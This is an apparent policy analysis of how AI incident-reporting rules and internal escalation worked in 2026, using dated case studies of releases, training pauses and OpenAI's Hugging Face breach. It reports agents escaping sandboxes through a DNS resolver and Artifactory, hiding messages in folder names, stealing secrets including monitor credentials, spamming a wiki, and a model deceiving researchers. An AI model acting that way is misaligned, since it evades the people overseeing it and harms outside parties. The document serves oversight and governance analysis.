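| California and New York incident rules | No, because there is no critical safety incident | None | |
| EU AI Act and code, incident rules | No, because there is no serious incident | None | |
| EU notice of a model with systemic risk | No, the notice concerns the model's general power | None for this result | |
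| California and New York summaries of internal risk | Only if the finding forms part of an assessment of risk from internal use | 15 May | 75 |
| California's public report | Yes, in summary | 1 June | 92 |
| EU Model Report | Yes, with the test results | 1 June, or 22 June with the full extension | 92 or 113 |

The state laws name expert-level help with biological weapons only in their definition of a catastrophic risk, and such a risk doesn't count as an incident until it comes true. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover the risk before then either, because it also requires a critical safety incident.

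The dates in the last two rows depend on the company's release plans. If the executives responsibly delay the release until 1 December, the public report and the Model Report also move to December. If they cancel the release, neither is due. A more worrying result can therefore take longer to reach people outside the company who might prepare for it, including officials who need to know that a competitor could soon build a model with the same ability.

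Officials might still learn of the finding sooner. A company generally has to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months for its most capable models already on the market, and the update must broadly describe how the abilities of future models may differ. If the update for the company's previous model was due in April, officials might learn from it that the next model was better at biology. But the code doesn't clearly require the company to include an individual test score from an unreleased model.

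OpenAI announced this kind of finding in August 2026, when it warned the public about Astra. The incident rules in this comparison didn't require that announcement.

### What the US government asked for in October 2026

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, but the federal government had not turned this demand into law by the end of November. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) linked the demand to Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems.

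The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement didn't specify any enforcement mechanism or penalty. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House have a strong reason to comply, although Fischer and Presta still found in late November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

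At its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance the next day. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which companies test models.

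The guidance covers far more than the state laws do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant action by an agent, without instructions, that compromises the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if no one outside the company is harmed. The guidance also defines a near-miss, in which an agent creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident without causing one. Hoefer reports that the guidance gives companies channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies.

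The incident that prompted the White House demand shows how much the definitions differ. One of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications through a real government website when it was supposed to use a practice form. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, but it would be hard to fit into California's law because it caused no injury and an unintended form submission isn't obviously deception that raises a catastrophic risk.

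Even this broad definition wouldn't cover the invented pathogen result, because the model was following the testers' instructions when it helped them. Federal guidance and state law both focus on models that misbehave, but a model that explains how to make a weapon when asked could be just as dangerous if the person asking intends harm.

Congress was considering stronger rules. Merken and Scarcella described one bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. By 4 December, members of Congress had also put forward the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none was law.

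Two proposed laws could get test results to officials without an incident report. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials would probably see important results while they could still stop the release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a worrying score the same day, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

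### Did OpenAI have a standard to follow?

After its agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, OpenAI claimed that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment. But the EU code it had signed set a standard for some kinds of incident. The code gives OpenAI five days to report a serious cyberattack by one of its models, and the break-in at Hugging Face appears to fit that category.

The wiki is a harder case because, as TNW pointed out, it involved no obvious security breach or serious harm and so fits none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI had a point, since the code's deadlines don't apply to misalignment as such.

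But the code does cover misalignment in other ways. It lists "misalignment with human intent" and "colluding" with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. If a model's tendencies change materially, or a near miss undermines the company's argument that the model is safe, the company must update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office. This duty applies only to models with a Model Report, and companies have a lot of freedom over timing. OpenAI could fairly complain that it had no clear deadline for reporting misalignment that hurts nobody. But it overlooks these duties when it claims more broadly to have no clear standard, although they require companies to tell regulators, not the public.

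OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki with the Commission, though it may not have been required to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that the Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September but wouldn't disclose when the report had arrived or which article it came under. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Hennis suggests that the code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases, because signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

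Fischer and Presta, by contrast, describe a report to the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. They write that the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, so filing it didn't settle whether OpenAI had met its obligations. OpenAI may have filed two reports, or the two accounts may describe the same report differently.

### Do short deadlines make reports worse?

One objection to short legal deadlines, as to fixed limits inside a company, is that early evidence is often unclear. Two days after a model disrupts a power grid, staff may not know how it got in or whether it has left anything behind. If they have to write a full report by then, they will either guess or take engineers away from stopping it. A wrong guess could send officials to warn the wrong people.

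The first notice can be partial. California's reporting form needs to cover only the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Both California and New York let companies file an amended report later. The EU code calls for more in the first report, including the chain of events and the company's planned response, but companies provide this only to the best of their knowledge and note what they don't yet know. They can leave the analysis of root causes for a later report, with updates due at least every four weeks and a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

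OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. After one of its agents breached an Australian government health data portal, the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

Partial notices don't remove the legal risk, though. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps a safety researcher. Lawyers may therefore want to check every sentence, and a short deadline gives them a reason to cut whatever they can't check. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records requests, which reduces this worry but doesn't stop officials from sharing the reports with other agencies.

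Companies may also treat a vague first notice as enough. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take. Even so, regulators could more easily ask questions about a vague notice than about an incident they haven't heard of.

### What remained open in December 2026

In Europe, it was still unclear whether the law requires a company to report a cyberattack by its model if the attack doesn't cause one of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Commission's published guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI could help settle the question. Hennis writes that the Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, while Merken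 and Scarcella put California's maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

In Washington, companies were waiting to learn what Michael's process would require. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's demand had raised questions within days. In mid-October the task force had set itself, or been given, a 120-day deadline, which would fall around mid-February 2027.

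*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to ask for alarming test results within days, without waiting for legislators to pass a new law.

California's law could be updated through a yearly review, the first of which is due by 1 January 2027. The review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers who make them, but it doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out dangerous test results.

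## What release decisions reveal about the speed of escalation

A dangerous test result doesn't start a fixed legal deadline, so the best dated evidence of how companies respond comes from releases they changed as a result. In the five cases below, Anthropic or OpenAI added safeguards, limited access or delayed a model because of test results. The public record gives most of the release dates and some of the decision dates. It doesn't give the day a chief executive or board first heard of the problem in any of the five, so outsiders can't calculate how long the warnings took to reach them.

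| Model | First alarming result | Decision | Government or outside evaluator | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Not public | Announced 22 May 2025 | US and UK institutes tested it before release, dates not public | 22 May 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Not public | Announced 17 July 2025 | UK institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
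| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | During training, date not public | Announced 7 April 2026 | Talks with US officials, dates not public | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In the days before 7 August 2026 | 6 or 7 August 2026 | Not public | From 3 September 2026, in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Not public | Announced 28 September 2026 | Not public | Planned for October 2026, then delayed |

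### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy in 2025 sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first activated it on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

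In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, according to the model's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. The difference was too large to dismiss, but it didn't prove that a novice could carry out the plan. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated safety executive, decided what such evidence meant.

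In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model had a substantial chance of needing ASL-3 protections. Its engineers therefore had at least 87 days to prepare filters that block weapons-related answers and controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. If they had started only when the Claude Opus 4 results came in, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the protections.

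But Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights. A company may therefore act early on uncertain evidence but with weaker safeguards than it had planned.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, also examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version after it believed the problem was largely fixed. The system card doesn't include the date of Apollo's advice or how long the advice took to reach the executives.

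### OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology

OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In the system card, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

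As with Anthropic, the first public sign was a forecast. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices this kind of help. OpenAI later recalled that in June, nearly four months after that warning and about a month before the release, it had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts. It also later wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had begun testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, so at least one government body was involved about two months before the release. But the institute could have tested the safeguards without being told of an alarming result, and OpenAI didn't say when it shared any results.

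OpenAI followed the same pattern with hacking. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models would probably reach its High level for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

With these forecasts, leaders can hear about an ability before any model has it, which makes the delay negative. The forecasts work best when abilities grow steadily from one model to the next. If an ability jumped suddenly, the company would depend on its tests and on how quickly staff report the results.

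How much a slow warning matters also depends on the rating. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model by release, but for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. If news of a High result takes six weeks to reach the chief executive, OpenAI can still meet its own rule as long as the launch is more than six weeks away. If the result is Critical, the model runs without the required safeguards for all six weeks.

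### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's executives restricted the model based on their own judgment of the danger. According to the system card, the restriction did not stem from the requirements of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Relying on their own judgment let the executives act without waiting for a formal finding. It also meant that outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision by comparing scores with thresholds, and that different executives might have released the model.

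Anthropic's staff started using the model on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement on 7 April. A draft announcement that leaked in late March already described giving defenders access first, which suggests that Anthropic had settled on at least the outline of its plan within about a month of starting internal use.

The government briefings are harder to date. Anthropic wrote in April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do for attackers and defenders, but it didn't say when those discussions began. If the first briefing was when internal use started, officials had six weeks' notice. If it was in the week of the announcement, they had a few days, and the companies in the programme may have known before some of the agencies that protect power grids and hospitals.

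Restricting access limited the danger to the public, but it did nothing about the risk inside Anthropic, where staff went on using the model.

### How much time precaution saved with Astra

Of the five cases, only OpenAI's handling of Astra has enough dates to measure how much time precaution gained. OpenAI tightened security in early August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. Even in this case, OpenAI's documents differ slightly on when staff reached the August conclusion. The post of 7 August says "last night", while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the date as 7 August.

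Staff needed the extra weeks because the first tests were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

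If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, the stricter controls would have started on 1 September, 25 days later than they did and two days before the first customers got the model. The delay that matters for safety is how long a dangerous model runs without suitable protection. OpenAI shortened that time by acting while still uncertain, even though its staff took just as long to become sure.

The saving was partial, because OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security rules. The precautions were also expensive. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of its computing jobs were still paused, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A company that took such precautions after every doubtful score would soon look for reasons to treat fewer scores as doubtful.

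Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promising it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". Like the Mythos restriction, this gave a few organisations a head start, but it was due to last only days, although OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers.

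The date US officials first saw Astra's results isn't public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with a voluntary federal review of new models in August, but that the government hadn't released the details.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the first release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version because its researchers had raised safety concerns. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Some reports, including *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), said that OpenAI had cancelled the model, but the company called it a delay.

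The problem this time was the model's behaviour in internal tests, where it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent is more useful to customers but also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

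The concerns started with researchers and changed the launch plan, but we don't know when the researchers first noticed the behaviour, whom they told, or who made the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, so the warning reached the decision-makers before release, but anywhere from a few days to several weeks could have passed between the first bad test and the announcement.

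The timing makes it harder to attribute the decision to the test results alone. OpenAI had paused training only days before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. Under less scrutiny, the same findings might have led to a quieter fix.

### The September training pause

OpenAI announced on 25 or 26 September, depending on the account, that it had stopped training its most advanced models. The better-supported explanation is an escape by its agents on Sunday 20 September. OpenAI's technical report tied the pause to that escape, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gave the same cause a month later. The timing could suggest a different cause, because the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its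 agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, a separate incident reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

The model was working on an information-search task in a test environment that should have had no internet access. It found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

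TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives timings from OpenAI's report that are far more precise than anything published about a test score:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system raises an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes later |
| The automatic shutdown should stop the run | It fails |
| A person stops the run by hand | About 2.5 hours later |

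The warning reached a human almost at once, so nearly all of the delay came afterwards. If this was one of the severe alerts covered by OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by about two hours. The person who acknowledged the page may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, or may have acknowledged it without understanding what the model was doing. The published timings don't show which.

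Five days then passed before OpenAI told the public. It may have stopped the work before then, since Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped". The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of those models with tools. OpenAI wouldn't resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own defences again. It also planned to train a fresh version of the model that escaped. Training had restarted by 24 October, so the pause lasted less than five weeks even if it began on the day of the escape.

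This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The public heard about the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Kahn concluded from the September escape that the security improvements OpenAI made after the first pause had not been enough. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has reported everything from that weekend. Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

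Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that the company had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

### Less time to test

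A finding can change a release only if testers make it before the launch. The earliest accounts of shrinking test periods show how quickly they shrank. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, staff had roughly a week for the main safety tests of GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, a Washington Post investigation (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024). Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

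In April 2025, Criddle's Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, which was due out that month. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, and they would still have been undetected at release. Former staff also objected that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

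OpenAI answered that automated tests had made it more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones. The first point is partly convincing, because a computer can run thousands of hacking tasks overnight that would once have taken people weeks. But automation helps much less with laboratory trials, experts' attempts to break a model's safeguards, or arguments over what an ambiguous score means.

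The evidence for 2026 models is thin, because OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't say how long testing took in total. Four weeks passed between the first doubts about Astra and its release, and Claude Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before outside organisations got it. Both periods are far longer than the week or less that people described in 2024 and 2025. But these were the models that had alarmed their makers most, so they probably got more time than usual. Routine releases were coming quickly. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it announced the GPT-6.1 Astra delay, and it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra.

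Short gaps between releases leave less time to rerun a strange result, and the same few specialists may be judging several models at once. Short gaps don't prove that testing was short, since a company can test one model while it launches another.

### Which decisions companies publish

These cases make escalation look faster than it is, because companies have good reason to announce warnings that worked. If a worrying score gets no further than a team lead and the model is released on schedule, there is no changed release to study.

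Publishing only some warnings could greatly distort the average time they appear to take. Suppose five warnings at a company take 2, 3, 4, 60 and 90 days to reach the chief executive, and the company publishes only the first three. Outsiders would calculate an average of 3 days, when the true average is about 32.

Companies have delayed disclosing awkward incidents before. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German wiki while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

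Announcing caution can also be good for business, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how capable the model is. By late summer the leading companies were competing to look careful. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the first training pauses were a direct result of Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Fortune quoted Roon, a commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time companies would act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". If outside pressure prompted a pause, the date of the pause is weak evidence of how quickly an internal warning travelled.

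The bias is weaker than it was. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the reporting framework OpenAI introduced in September began with six cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The company's account of the 20 September escape included details that reflect badly on it, such as the failed shutdown and the two and a half hours that followed. But the framework covers misbehaviour by models, so it doesn't require OpenAI to publish a high score on a hacking or biology test that staff reported late, or one that leaders heard about and decided to ignore.

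## How early signs failed to reach OpenAI's incident leaders in 2026

Companies seldom publish warnings that did not lead to action, but OpenAI described several after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff first saw part of the problem in late May. The alert that led to a full response came seven to eight weeks later, on 19 July, after the break-in had ended.

Most of the dates come from a post OpenAI published on 26 August and from the longer technical report released with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives the findings of two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

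### Who saw what

OpenAI runs many of its tests and training tasks in sandboxes, isolated computers that often have no internet access. Agents in these sandboxes could still use Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became an unofficial message board.

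| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI saw it | Days since staff first saw the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message-board entry | Nobody, as far as is known | −14 |
| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | 0 |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff, who trace the scan to a hacking test and find the message board | 32 |
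| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory, and staff open a security incident | Incident responders and their leaders | 40 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | | 42 |
| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | Nobody | 45 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody | 46 |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Incident responders | 54 |
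| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Incident responders | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | | 56 |

The table counts from 26 May, but OpenAI says only that the team saw the activity "around the same time" as that day's events. If the team saw it on 31 May, the wait until the 19 July alert was 49 days instead of 54.

The message board existed for about two weeks before anyone is known to have noticed it, a short time compared with what followed. How to divide the remaining time depends on who could have stopped the agents. If only the leaders in charge of incident response could, escalation latency was about 54 days. But on 27 June the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. If they, or whoever took their advice, could have stopped it, the evidence reached someone with authority after 32 days, and the other 22 days were decision delay. OpenAI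 didn't say who made the final decision.

The delay also affected how the model behind the attack learned to behave. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, about 16 days after staff first saw the message board. The model that led the attack trained while the board and the route to the internet were both open. OpenAI could have closed both before that training began if it had acted on the May observation. It later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

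### Why the May observation went no further

OpenAI hasn't named the team that saw the activity in May or said whom the team told, if anyone. It wrote only that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why staff hadn't passed the information on, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

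The most likely explanation is that the people who made the observation didn't recognise it as a security incident. OpenAI wrote that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. Researchers who saw one agent leave a note for another might have treated it as an interesting result to study. This explains less well why the team didn't recognise an agent getting onto the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it as an incident, since that breaks a security control whatever the agent's reasons.

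The response to the 27 June alert is harder to explain as a problem of categories, because a security tool raised the alert and security staff investigated it. They found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages and to reach other machines, but they let the test continue. They may have considered hacking normal in this test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A network scan could look like part of the task.

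They also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before the alert, but OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July, eight days later. Detection had worked and the right department had the evidence, but staff there did not recognise its significance.

Executives may have had a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests. If so, leaders heard a concern and didn't act on it, and faster reporting wouldn't have fixed that part of the problem.

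### How the July repair missed the wider problem

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and WIRED noted that the company didn't explain the delay. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours later. They removed the shared credentials that agents had abused, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

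This response would have suited a break-in by an ordinary intruder. But the responders had repaired a software flaw, and the agents still had the same difficult tasks and the same tendency to look for ways around obstacles. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board by hiding messages in folder names.

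The agents soon worked much faster than the company's warnings travelled. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main new board within a few hours of its first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

It is not entirely clear what the responders knew about the old message board when they erased it. Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's responses to the outage, and Axios also reported that the company cleared the board. In its later post, OpenAI called this a "side effect" of rebuilding the server. Anyone who deleted the messages on purpose must have known they were there. But the earlier accounts may be loosely worded, since OpenAI had learned about the board by the time it gave the talk.

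Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected problematic behaviour, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. His criticism best fits the 27 June decision, because the on-call staff knew about the message board when they let the test run. It is less fair to the leaders who restarted testing on 7 July if they really didn't know about it, but they did know that agents had taken control of an internal server, which was already a strong reason to wait.

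### How OpenAI found out about the break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems but didn't name a culprit. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents had been posting messages about Hugging Face on an OpenAI server for more than a week.

The 19 July alert came from a different attack, in which agents tried to take over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken even longer to discover what they had done.

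Even after the alert, responders needed time to stop the agents:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the hacking tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

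According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now expects a pause within 30 minutes of its most severe alerts. In this case, a pause that fast would have come more than two hours before the theft.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Each company had some of the information needed to explain what had happened, and they worked it out once they shared their findings.

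OpenAI found the link with Hugging Face one day after the alert and told the public the next day, which is quick for an investigation of this size. By then, nine days had passed since the agents' first confirmed theft of data from Hugging Face's systems, and about eight weeks since the May observation.

### What OpenAI's later monitoring would have changed

OpenAI estimates that the monitors that now read its agents' reasoning would have paged the security team by early on 10 July, more than a day before the break-in and at least nine days before the actual alert. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these hacking tests.

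Nine days is a big improvement, and a prompt pause could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the page would still have come about six weeks after people at OpenAI first saw the message board, and it would have helped only if staff acted on it. The on-call staff who investigated the 27 June alert had two weeks in which they could have prevented the break-in by stopping the test, but they judged that there was no need to stop it.

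OpenAI's estimate also doesn't explain what happened in May. The first message board developed during training runs, and the company was already monitoring many such runs. OpenAI hasn't said whether these runs had no monitor, the monitor missed the activity, or it raised an alert that led to no action.

### The training pause

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the hacking tests. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model's family. On 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

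OpenAI then went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It moved staff to security and alignment work, tried to break through its own defences, and used smaller training runs to check how its models behaved before starting the largest one. OpenAI's post of 26 August doesn't include the date the pause began, so it can't be used to calculate the delay between the link to Hugging Face and the decision to pause.

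The company wrote that this work came at "significant cost" and delayed its research. Stopping a single hacking test on 27 June would have cost the company far less. The on-call staff couldn't make that comparison at the time, because they knew stopping would lose the test but didn't yet understand the danger.

### The German wiki

While some agents were leaving notes in Artifactory, others were posting on a public website. These agents had ordinary web-search tasks and were supposed to have read-only access to websites. On 24 May they found a way to post on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later counted roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

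A volunteer noticed the agents' activity before OpenAI is known to have noticed it. Willison dates a moderator's first clean-up to 2 June, nine days after the agents' first post. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 21 June, somebody using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. It is good evidence that someone at the company knew, but it doesn't show that the visitor told a manager or that OpenAI stopped the agents, since their task might have ended on its own. A last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July suggests that nobody had fully closed the route.

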